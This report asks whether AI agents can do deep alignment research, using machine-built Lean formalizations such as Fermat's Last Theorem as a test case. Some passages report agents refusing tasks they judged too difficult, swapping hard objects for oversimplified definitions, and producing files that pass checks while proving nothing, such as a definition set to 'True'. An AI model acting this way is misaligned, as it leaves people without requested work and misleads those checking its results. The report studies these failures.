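# Can AI agents do deep alignment research, or only the routine parts?

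## What the question means and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Research ranges from laboratory experiments to questions close to philosophy. In a typical experiment, researchers train a small language model to lie about one subject, then test whether a detector that reads the model's internal activity can identify the lies. This produces a score that anyone with the model can check by rerunning the test. A typical theoretical question is what distinguishes a system that deceives from one that is mistaken. Rerunning the detector will not answer that question, because researchers have to decide what counts as a lie before they can build the test.

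AI agents are language models that work through long tasks, running code and reading the results, without a person directing each step. They can already do much of the experimental work. Deep alignment research also means finding the ideas and definitions the experiments depend on, and it is much less clear whether agents can do that.

The answer matters because some AI companies' safety plans rely on AI doing alignment research. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the main reason to automate this work is that humans will probably run out of time if AI labour speeds up the building of increasingly capable systems while safety work depends on slow and scarce humans. If agents can do only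 the routine part, they will run experiments quickly, but the hard questions will still wait for the same few people, and the plans will fail where they are most needed.

The plan can't skip the hard questions either. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers study stand-ins instead, such as honesty tests, and someone has to judge how well the results apply to the real situation.

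Mathematics is a useful test case because a computer can check the proofs and the record often shows who supplied the ideas and who did the rest. But it is an easier case than alignment, which has no general checker of that kind, so success in mathematics carries over only in part.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The main one in this report is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, distinguishes between using a computer to find a proof and using one to verify it. Verification is stricter, since each step must be justified by earlier definitions and theorems, and ultimately by axioms. A small core program called the kernel does this checking and, according to Lean's reference manual, does nothing else.

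It therefore makes no difference who or what wrote the proof, or how ugly it is. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the number theorist Alex Kontorovich (2025) includes a proof that even an expert in formal proof could barely follow, written by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system. Lean accepted the proof, and Kontorovich, who already knew the claim was true, moved on to the next goal.

Formal libraries are shared bodies of definitions and proved theorems that new proofs can use instead of starting from the axioms. Lean's main library is Mathlib. In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) counted 254,173 declarations in it (theorems, definitions and the like) across about 2.36 million lines. They class it as human-written because people review every contribution, even where AI tools drafted some of the text. The library saves a lot of work. In a worked example, Kontorovich replaced a 140-line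 formal proof that the square root of 2 is irrational with a single citation of Mathlib's version.

Even numbers are enough to show how the pieces of formal mathematics differ.

The *concept* is the idea that some whole numbers split into two equal parts. People had this idea thousands of years before anyone had a formal language to express it. A *formal definition* is the concept written precisely enough for a proof assistant to use. In Lean's textbook, a natural number a is even when a = 2 × b for some natural number b. A *statement* is a claim in the same formal language, which may be true or false, for example that the sum of two even numbers is even.

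A *proof* is the chain of steps that establishes the statement. If a is even, then a = 2 × m for some m. If b is even, then b = 2 × n for some n. So a + b = 2 × m + 2 × n = 2 × (m + n), and m + n is the number the definition requires. A *lemma* is a proved statement used mainly as a step towards proving something bigger. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational uses another small lemma about evenness, that a whole number is even if its square is even.

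### Inventing, stating and checking

Writing a mathematical definition involves three jobs: inventing a concept, stating it formally, and checking that the formal version matches what its author meant. The common picture of AI in mathematics, in which machines fill in lemmas while people write the definitions, treats these as a single job. An agent could be very good at one of them and very bad at another.

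Inventing the concept of an even number meant noticing that the numbers divisible by two belong together and deserve a name. In research, new concepts usually come from problems people already have. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) describes mathematicians creating concepts to deal with such problems, then revising them when attempted proofs fail. Concepts can change even after their definitions appear in textbooks. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) argues against treating definitions as fixed, because mathematicians refine, reorganize and sometimes replace concepts as practice changes.

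Stating involves real choices, though it looks like clerical work by comparison. According to LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Even* page, Mathlib calls a even when a = r + r for some r, which differs from the textbook's definition but resembles Euclid's, in which an even number is one divisible into two equal parts. Mathlib's wording needs only addition, so it applies to many things besides whole numbers, and it mirrors the library's definition of a square, a = r × r. Mathlib's older definition was a = 2 × c, and after the change several proofs needed an extra step to get from one form to the other. Such a change is possible because, as Asher and Pellegrino explain, a definition and the basic results about it work like a module in a program. Most of the library relies on those results, so the maintainers can change the definition underneath them.

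Formally stating a theorem can also be a bottleneck. In September 2025, Kontorovich could not formally state most of the theorems he cared about because the libraries of formalized mathematics were too small. Agents have since done a great deal of library-building, and one AI-written library, Tau Ceti, has nearly three times as many lines as Mathlib.

As for checking, suppose someone defines evenness as before but types "real number" where the textbook has "natural number". Then 3 is even, because 3 = 2 × 1.5, and so is every other number. Every step of the lemma's proof above still works, so Lean accepts it. This is a *misformalization*, a formal definition or statement that the proof assistant accepts although it does not express what its author meant. One way to catch this error is to try to prove that 3 is not even and fail, but someone has to think of trying that and already know that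 3 should be odd.

Kontorovich got some help with this from AlphaProof, which searches for a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation at the same time. It disproved "embarrassingly many" of the intermediate claims he had written, usually because he had left out an assumption. This works well for catching false claims, but it can't catch the problem with the real-number version of evenness, where the lemma is true but doesn't mean what was intended.

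### A test for what holds a problem up

The same distinctions let us sort research problems, in alignment or any other field, by whether we could write down today a statement or measure and accept any result that meets it as a solution.

If the answer is yes, the problem is *execution-limited*. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a clear example. Mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century what would settle it, and a proof in Lean would do, however long or ugly. More labour could solve a problem like this, but that labour may include developing new concepts, because "execution-limited" only means that the goal is clear. Fermat's Last Theorem had a one-line statement for more than 350 years, and the proof that Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s used whole theories that nobody had in Fermat's day.

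A problem is *specification-limited* when people understand a concept informally but have no trustworthy measure or formal statement of it. For example, a good teacher can often tell from a short conversation whether a pupil understands fractions. But if a written exam becomes the official standard, some pupils will pass by memorizing the kinds of question that come up, and extra work aimed at the exam may only produce more pupils who pass this way.

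An experiment can measure something other than what it was meant to, and this can be hard to notice. In a LessWrong comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader describes looking up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Both experiments would presumably give the same figures if repeated. The reader attributed the difference to an unstated false assumption in one experiment, which meant it measured something else. The suggestion in the exchange that followed was that the chemicals leave the gap between the cells well before the cells reabsorb them. A biologist who trusted the wrong experiment would have wrongly answered yes to the test.

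A problem is *concept-limited* when nobody can say what would count as a solution. One example is the question of why there is something rather than nothing. People have offered answers for centuries without agreeing on what a successful one would look like, so more work produces more answers but no way to rank them.

Problems can move between these classes. Causation was long a puzzle for philosophers, and then the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it a mathematical treatment. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commenting under adamShimi (2021), *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, argued that Pearl had cleared up a confusion about causation, not just formalized an idea people already understood. adamShimi replied that later work at MIRI had questioned some of Pearl's assumptions, so even this work may be unfinished.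 The example also suggests that inventing an idea and stating it can happen together, since people sometimes find out what they mean by trying to write it down.

A yes can be wrong in a worse way than in the neurotransmitter case, because a question can have a precise measure and still rest on a bad concept. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and the Earth's speed through it seemed like a sensible thing to measure. They abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use the aether as an example of a whole field misjudging an idea.

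Carlsmith draws a related distinction based on how people can evaluate research. They can judge some results by whether a number went up, some by the methods of normal science and mathematics, and some only by thinking them through. He calls only the last kind "conceptual research". Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but he does not count it because experiments could test it. This report uses *conceptual alignment research* in Carlsmith's sense, which is narrower than adamShimi's. adamShimi's version covers most work on clarifying ideas such as deception or power-seeking.

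### Deep and difficult are different things

In this report, a problem is difficult if solving it takes a lot of skilled work, and deep if solving it takes a new concept. The two often go together, so they are easy to confuse.

Kontorovich's field, analytic number theory, has many proofs that run to dozens of pages. They combine many lemmas, each valid only for a limited range of its parameters, and these ranges must all fit together at the end. One wrong minus sign can invalidate the main result. Such a proof can be extremely difficult even if it uses only concepts every specialist already knows.

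His example from topology is the opposite case. Mathematicians began with open intervals on the number line, then extended the idea of openness to any space with a notion of distance. Felix Hausdorff showed that they could drop distance. The modern definition fits in one sentence, and a large part of modern mathematics uses it. Any collection of subsets can count as the open sets if it contains the empty set, the whole space, every union of its members, and the overlap of any two of them.

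So solving a hard problem doesn't by itself show that an AI has done deep research. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that a major conjecture may fall to a new conceptual idea or to a powerful extension of existing methods. Both kinds of success may have appeared in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which tested four AI systems, using models available in May 2026, on ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the problem author's published proof of a similar result. On a problem about random processes, one system found an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. That is closer to deep research, though a new argument doesn't necessarily contain a new concept.

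Abouzaid and colleagues think finding the right definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving things, but they say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well AI systems find definitions and frameworks. One attempt already existed, in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*. Its system had to formulate and relate two definitions of the Euler characteristic, a number that for a solid such as a cube equals corners minus edges plus faces (8 − 12 + 6 = 2). This is a reasonable place to start, but mathematicians have known the Euler characteristic for centuries, so the judges could recognize it. They would have no known answer to compare against if the concept were new.

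## Who writes what in machine-built formal libraries

Nobody has a good test yet of how well AI systems find new concepts, but large formalization projects leave a record of who did the other work. These projects rewrite mathematics already proved on paper so that a proof assistant can check it. Someone has to write a blueprint, a plan that breaks the proof into small statements and shows how they depend on each other. Someone also has to write the formal definitions and proofs, and check that the finished result means what it should.

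In September 2025, people still wrote the blueprint and an AI system filled it in. By August 2026, the projects were much larger and agents were writing nearly all the definitions, intermediate statements and proofs.

### A blueprint that people wrote

The prime number theorem estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and its strong form puts a tighter limit on the error. In September 2025, the start-up Math, Inc. announced that Gauss, its system of AI agents, had formalized the strong form in Lean. Poiroux (2025), writing for the company in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, explained that people wrote the blueprint, though language models supplied some of its informal proofs.

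When Gauss got stuck on a statement, it produced an analysis of what had gone wrong. The problem might be an incorrect formal statement, too big a step, or occasionally a mistake in the informal mathematics. A person then rewrote that part of the blueprint, often by adding intermediate statements. One lemma about antiderivatives ended up with a network of smaller lemmas beneath it. Adam Topaz, who joined the discussion, thought most of the lemmas were steps that an ordinary proof would leave implicit. People also checked the most important Lean statements by hand.

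The project needed very few new definitions. Jason Rute, another participant, counted about 30 and called them "all really basic, sometimes trivial". Filippo Nuccio searched the code for two Lean keywords that introduce new kinds of mathematical object and found neither. He would have expected a human team to introduce some new kinds of object in a project this big.

This may reflect the choice of theorem as much as the limits of Gauss. Rute noted that Math, Inc. had picked a result that uses existing definitions, and he thought Fermat's Last Theorem would be "a very different beast". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who was leading a human project to formalize Fermat, was also unsure how well such systems would handle definitions, especially in Mathlib's style.

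### From one paper to 26 textbooks

Gauss's next big results concerned the densest way to pack equal spheres. Maryna Viazovska solved this problem in eight dimensions in 2016, then in 24 dimensions with four colleagues. For the eight-dimensional proof, Gauss built on a human project that had already split the argument into small tasks. For the 24-dimensional proof, "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else", Poiroux said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. Gauss turned the paper into about 120,000 lines of Lean.

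Nobody wrote a blueprint for Gauss this time. The test may have been easier than it sounds, because Gauss had just finished the closely related eight-dimensional proof, which the human team had spent two years on.

In March 2026 researchers at Meta went from formalizing a paper to formalizing a whole book, a graduate text on algebraic combinatorics with more than 500 pages. They divided the work among agents running Claude Opus 4.5 (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026, *Automatic Textbook Formalization*). "Sketcher" agents each took a chunk of the book, such as a chapter, and wrote all its definitions and theorem statements in Lean, leaving the proofs to "prover" agents. One set of reviewer agents compared the statements with the book, and another judged code quality. After a week the agents had proved all 340 target results, in about 130,000 lines of code.

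Of roughly 30,000 agent runs, only 85 were sketchers, compared with 8,704 provers and 6,797 mathematical reviewers. The first draft of the definitions therefore took few runs, but getting the definitions to fit together was harder. Agents defined one type of object three separate times, and when the system later introduced a shared version, one of the old ones remained because 8,000 lines of code relied on it. They also defined one difficult operation incorrectly twice, in different ways. The researchers spot-checked key statements and definitions and stopped the run a few times to get status reports, but deliberately avoided studying the proofs.

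*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's second project, which covered 26 textbooks. An "orchestrator" agent read each book and drew up a graph of tasks, so agents did the planning too. Human help ranged from none to a few general messages a day, such as a suggestion to break a hard task into lemmas. The agents produced more than 45,000 declarations and completed 71.3% of the target statements, but they didn't finish any of the books.

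The agents did best where Mathlib already contained the groundwork. They completed 98.9% of the targets in the real analysis book, using about 13 lines of code per completed statement, and 40% in the Lie groups book, at about 684 lines each. When a task required much new groundwork, agents often refused to continue because they thought it was too difficult, and some replaced a hard object, such as a manifold, with an oversimplified definition. People still had to choose and order the books and reconcile their different conventions.

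In May 2026, agents could write definitions in bulk but still struggled when a subject needed many layers of them, as Fermat's Last Theorem does.

### How a shared graph of statements works

The Fermat project ran on Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University. When many agents edit the same files, they get in each other's way, and a change to one lemma can force Lean to recheck everything that depends on it. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by separating each statement from its proof.

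Every statement has its own card, which contains a description in ordinary language, the formal statement, and a list of the definitions and library files the statement depends on. Nobody can edit the statement after publication. Any agent can submit a proof or disproof.

A proof can also use statements from other cards, including ones not yet proved. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch. Lean checks that the theorem follows if those statements are true, and each unproved statement becomes a new task.

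Their main example is a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. If you choose more than half of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one chosen corner is next to at least √n other chosen corners. On an ordinary cube, any five corners include one that is next to at least two of the others.

Huang's proof uses a square table of numbers, a matrix, with one row and one column for each corner. The entry for two neighbouring corners is 1 or −1, and every other entry is 0. A matrix like this has a set of characteristic numbers, its eigenvalues. The proof-sketch brings together three main lemmas:

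- Half of the 2ⁿ eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
- If you keep only m of the N rows, and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least as big as number N − m + 1 on the original list, counting from the largest.
- Some chosen corner has at least as many chosen neighbours as the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix.

Suppose we keep the rows for just over half the corners, so that N = 2ⁿ and m = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. Then N − m + 1 = 2ⁿ⁻¹. Eigenvalue number 2ⁿ⁻¹ on the list is the last one equal to √n, so the smaller matrix has an eigenvalue of at least √n, and some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours.

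Lean can check this reasoning before anyone has proved the lemmas. Different agents can then prove them separately, without looking at the main theorem, and the platform marks the theorem as proved when the last lemma is done. An agent can also split a lemma into smaller lemmas, and split those in turn. But Huang had already thought of the matrix and shown how the lemmas fit together, so the agents were dividing up work on an existing plan.

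The graph also helps agents correct mistakes. In the same project, one agent based a proof sketch on a statement that left out a boundary condition. A second agent proved the statement false, and the first posted a corrected version that completed that part of the proof.

Normally a person approves the goal, the definitions and the main lemmas of a Prove2Me project before work begins. Agents can then add as many smaller lemmas as they like. For people who can't read Lean, a separate agent translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original, and the person then compares the two. Chen and colleagues say that people still choose what to formalize, divide it into main steps and judge whether the formal statements mean what they should. In the Fermat run, however, agents did most of the dividing and judging.

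### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's project to formalize it has funding until September 2029. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem* page credits the project's proof route almost entirely to the mathematician Richard Taylor. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard recalls that formalizing 2,000 pages of technical mathematics looked very difficult in 2023, so he proposed only to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s rather than formalize a complete proof.

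In August 2026, agents running an internal Claude model wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote "no mathematics and no Lean" beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, but they occasionally commented on priorities. One message read "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", which only somebody who knew the proof would write.

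The agents also worked from a great deal of human mathematics. They followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's proof, and took the opening part of the argument from the Imperial project's blueprint. They adapted 106 files from that project and from flt-regular, an earlier formal proof that covers some of the exponents. They built on Mathlib throughout.

The argument starts by supposing that a solution exists. That solution would give an elliptic curve (a curve defined by a certain kind of cubic equation) with very strange properties. Wiles's method shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetrical kind of function. Results by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then imply that a modular form exists in a particular small family. That family is empty, so the solution can't exist. Mathematicians had worked out all these ideas by 1995.

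#### Why earlier attempts failed

The first attempts did not use Prove2Me, the platform developed by Columbia's DAPLab group. Anthropic reports that the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab adds that the agents duplicated work. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from these attempts.

The shared graph served as external memory, so an agent could look up which statements were still open and pick one without remembering how the whole proof fitted together. Keeping statements and proofs in separate files sped up Lean's checks, and the ordinary-language descriptions let agents search for results they could reuse.

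The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* treats the platform as the only thing that changed between failure and success. That is plausible, but Anthropic did not report a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues similarly say they can't separate the effects of better coordination and better models in their own smaller projects.

#### How the agents worked and checked each other

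Dozens of agents working in parallel had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

Much of this was groundwork. The agents had to define and develop many objects that Mathlib lacked, including modular curves and their Jacobians, which are standard in modern number theory.

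The published exposition left the agents many decisions. On the fifth day, an agent got stuck while classifying certain objects on a curve made of two lines glued together at several points. It switched to an algebraic method of John Milnor's, which builds an object on the whole curve from matching objects on the parts. On the ninth day, an agent found what it called a "beautiful route" to a lemma by counting zeros on a circle, but dropped it because the proof would have needed a tool the project didn't have. The methods were familiar and mathematicians make choices like these every day, but nobody had told the agents which methods to use.

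The agents were less good at estimating how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, the estimate in their shared plan for the rest of Mazur's theorem was still one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. Five days later, an agent finished a step marked "weeks" in a little over two hours, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.

Before working on a statement, agents usually asked others to check that it was true as written. These checks caught several false statements early, but reviewers also made mistakes. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case was fine, and another agent found a counterexample by computing that case.

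About an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to another lemma that a reviewer had passed. The reviewer had cancelled a multiplication from both sides of an equation, which works with ordinary numbers but not in every number system. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 6 and doubling 12 both give 12. The lemma failed for a similar reason. The reviewer rechecked its argument, agreed that it was wrong, and decided to post a correction.

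These reviews mainly saved effort. Agents would have wasted time trying to prove a false lemma, but Lean would not have accepted a proof. A badly chosen definition in the middle of the project could not weaken the final theorem either, because the theorem's statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A person therefore needed to vouch for only that one line.

#### The final check

At 10 pm on the eleventh day, the Prove2Me platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. One of the agents warned its human colleagues not to call it formalized yet. The platform had checked each proof only against the statements it used, so someone still had to confirm that all the proofs fitted together.

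The team recompiled every proof outside the platform the next morning and built everything as a single Lean project the day after. It then ran two outside checking programs. One confirmed that the theorem matched a reference version written using only Mathlib, and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. The other, an independent version of the kernel written in a different programming language, also accepted everything. Buzzard compiled the code himself too. He had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then read the hundred or so lines it found for signs of cheating.

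The result is a complete proof but a poor library. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the work, Claude pointed out that the major theorems proved along the way appear only in the restricted forms the argument needs. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files duplicate one in another file word for word, and the code would fail most of Mathlib's basic requirements for contributions.

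#### What Buzzard makes of it

Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, and he thinks the formal version adds nothing to the mathematics. He wrote that it "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof". In *FLT*, on his blog Xena, he also notes that it is not the modern proof he has been formalizing himself.

He is far more impressed by what it shows about formalization. A group of agents worked through thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, so he expects mathematicians will soon be able to formalize new research as it appears. He told Anthropic that machine-written formal mathematics is now solid enough to build on, because this proof has many layers that depend on each other.

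That answers much of the doubt he had raised a year earlier, because it shows that agents can write definitions for a subject this demanding. But he had been especially unsure about definitions in Mathlib's style, and these are not in that style. His project also promised a document for exploring the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one.

### The longest proof and a library of foundations

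Two projects from the company Axiom were larger than Fermat in different ways. In late October 2026 it released the first, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as every whole number breaks down into primes, and the classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages.

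Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave the agents an initial blueprint to work from, which they have published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. They also list 31 human contributors there, eight of them as mathematical contributors.

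Mathematicians had developed the strategy decades earlier. In 1954 Richard Brauer stressed studying symmetries that cancel out when done twice, such as turning a cube through 180 degrees, along with the symmetries that commute with them, meaning that the order in which the two are done doesn't matter. Nine years later Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group contains a symmetry that cancels out when done twice, except for some groups in which all the symmetries commute, so Brauer's approach could be applied to all the difficult cases.

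Following this strategy still took more than transcribing the published proof. Most of the errors found in that proof were small, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from it. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and used a different one. The work also produced a new result in group theory.

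A week or so later, Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on the foundations of algebraic geometry. The Lean version has some 16 million lines, according to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. Its value lies in thousands of definitions, constructions and lemmas that other people and agents can use in new proofs, rather than in a single final theorem.

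This project required more than filling in lemmas, but the human text was unusually well suited to formalization. Johan de Jong started the Stacks Project in 2005, and he and hundreds of contributors gave every result a permanent label, stated every assumption, and linked each step to the results it uses, so the text is already close to a blueprint. Axiom also credits the Lean and Mathlib communities with years of work on the abstractions that organize the library.

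### What moved between 2025 and 2026

The table shows who supplied each part. Lean checked all the proofs, so the last column covers what people or other programs did beyond that.

| Project | Concepts and strategy | Blueprint | Formal definitions | Proofs | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem, September 2025 | Earlier number theorists | People, who revised it when Gauss got stuck | About 30 basic ones, mostly on top of existing libraries | Gauss, with some adapted human code | People checked key statements |
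| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions, by March 2026 | Viazovska and four colleagues | None; Gauss had the paper | Gauss | Gauss | Verification after the run |
| Meta's combinatorics textbook, March 2026 | The textbook's author and earlier mathematicians | Agents, following the book | Agents | Agents | Reviewer agents; people spot-checked |
| Meta's 26 textbooks, May 2026 | The textbooks' authors and earlier mathematicians | Agents, following each book | Agents | Agents, for 71.3% of targets | AI judges; experts inspected one book |
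| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | Wiles, Taylor, Ribet, Mazur and others | Agents, following a published exposition and part of a human blueprint | Agents, plus Mathlib and adapted files | Agents, plus adapted files | The team ran outside checkers; Buzzard did his own checks |
| Classification of finite simple groups, October 2026 | About 100 group theorists | Axiom gave agents an initial version | Agents, under staff direction | Agents, under staff direction | Staff consulted group theorists about the errors |
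| Stacks Project, November 2026 | Generations of algebraic geometers | The human text, with its labels and links | Agents | Agents | Labels let readers compare the code with the text |

Writing formal definitions is the task that shifted most from people to AI agents. In September 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that an AI system could handle a project with many definitions, but by the following autumn agents had done so several times. Agents also took over much of the detailed planning. People writing the blueprint for the prime number theorem had to spell out steps that most mathematicians would skip, while the Fermat agents broke a published argument into tens of thousands of statements themselves.

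The cost of human supervision and computing also seems to have fallen quickly, though it is hard to say by how much. Meta's formalization of a combinatorics book cost around $100,000 in March. By the end of July, six agents on two consumer subscriptions had formalized a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty, at a similar length, for about $400. Chen and colleagues warn that the first figure is a metered price and the second a flat monthly fee, and that the books and models also differed.

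In every project, people had invented the concepts and found the overall strategy, usually decades earlier, so the first column of the table did not change. This is weak evidence that agents can't do those things, because formalizing a known proof gives them little reason to try. But it also means there is no evidence that they can in the 13 million lines on Fermat or the 43 million lines on group theory.

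People also still decided what was worth formalizing and kept some responsibility for checking what the results meant. The amount of checking depends on the project. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people only needed to make sure the final theorem's statement was right, because Lean checked the rest. The Stacks library has no single final theorem, so anyone who uses one of its definitions in a new theorem needs that definition to be right.

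## Why a proof checker cannot tell whether a definition is right

Lean offers little help with judging a definition because its kernel checks only that a proof follows from the definitions, which it takes as given. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It describes increasingly strict checks against missing steps, hidden axioms and code written to fool the checker. These checks are useful only if the formal statement means what its author intended, and even the strictest cannot rule out human error in that statement.

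### Proving a theorem about primes when there are none

Around 2002, Jeremy Avigad and two students at Carnegie Mellon University used Isabelle, another proof assistant, to prove the law of quadratic reciprocity. The law relates two yes-or-no questions about different odd primes p and q. The first is whether some square leaves the same remainder as p when divided by q, and the second is the same question with p and q swapped. The answers match unless both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case the answers differ. For example, both answers are yes for 5 and 11, but they differ for 3 and 7.

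Isabelle accepted the proof even though its library defined primes incorrectly, as Avigad (2019) recalls in *Automated reasoning for the working mathematician*. The team later showed that no integer was prime under this definition.

Avigad does not say what the mistake was, but it is easy to make one with the same effect. Suppose we call an integer p prime if it is greater than 1 and the only integers that divide it are 1 and p. This would be right if we considered only positive integers. But −1 divides every integer (7 is −1 × −7, for instance), so no integer is prime under this definition.

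Every claim about "all primes" then has a short proof. Suppose p is prime. Since −1 divides p, the definition requires −1 to equal either 1 or p. It doesn't equal 1, and it can't equal p because p is greater than 1. This is a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The same few lines prove that all primes are even, that all primes are odd, and that quadratic reciprocity holds. A proof assistant would be correct to accept all three, because they follow from the definition.

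Avigad's team corrected the definition, and their proof still worked after what he calls an "easy fix". So the proof can't have relied on there being no primes, presumably because the team was formalizing a known argument about actual primes. An AI system that searches for any proof the checker will accept lacks this protection, since it might find the contradiction first and stop. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a comparable failure in the agent system LeanMarathon. Mathlib lacked the theory the agents needed for one run, and they produced a file that passed every structural check but established nothing mathematically.

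### How machine-written definitions go wrong

In his March 2026 lectures, *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project*, Damiano Testa said that AI-written definitions and statements tend to contain more misformalizations than human ones, and to be less efficient and harder to maintain. He thinks people quickly notice when a definition departs from its intended meaning, while agents are less aware of the context. He gave no figures. He also said that code like this could not scale to the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom's agents finished seven months later. Either the code had improved a lot by then, or poor definitions hinder finishing a proof less than he expected.

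Some failures are crude. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes several, and each new guard the researchers added caught one kind but missed the next. One Lean file defined "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as "True". After the researchers added a guard against such placeholders, the system wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem. Another file had faithful definitions but only half the theorem.

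Some mistakes in definitions are easy to miss even in a careful reading. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems stated in Lean, warns that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A formula copied exactly from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean. The textbook may also leave out an assumption that every specialist takes for granted, or be wrong.

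*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) audited a library that agents built from a numerical analysis textbook. The most common mismatch was a Lean version that covered only part of a textbook statement. Agents also added assumptions that the book doesn't make, such as a limit on the size of a matrix. The resulting theorems are true but cover fewer cases than the originals.

### How often it happens

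*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. Two language models graded how well each translation kept the original meaning, and a translation passed only if both gave it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of 59 translations, the results matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers in 54 cases.

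An agent using GPT-5.2 wrote Lean code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also passed the test. People reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed the test, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. So more than a quarter of the translations that compiled had a different meaning from the textbook statements.

Lean's error messages caused part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with and without each of its tools and found that feedback from Lean accounted for most of the improvement in how often its translations compiled. Nearly half of that improvement came from translations that failed the test for meaning. An agent that keeps editing until the error messages stop can end up with a statement that compiles but means something different from the original.

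Newer models do much better. When each model had one attempt per statement, the GPT-5.2 judge accepted 83% of translations from GPT-6 Astra, 83% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 21% from GPT-5.2. The judge rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a further review found only four real errors among them. Misformalization of textbook statements therefore seems to have become rare, although Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models and so was partly reviewing its own translations.

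Research mathematics is harder to translate correctly. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), a set of 178 research-level examples, the best agent's translations compiled 61.8% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 11.2% of the time. On that paper's own benchmark, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code kept the right meaning in 41.9% of cases alone and 79.8% with the help of the paper's system.

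People make these mistakes too. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers found errors in 118 of the 371 formal statements in ProofNet and at least 58 of the 672 in PutnamBench, both benchmarks that people wrote by hand. The newest models may well make fewer mistakes than the people who wrote ProofNet, though nobody has compared them on the same problems. Testa's comparison looks stronger if the humans are Mathlib's contributors, whose work other people review.

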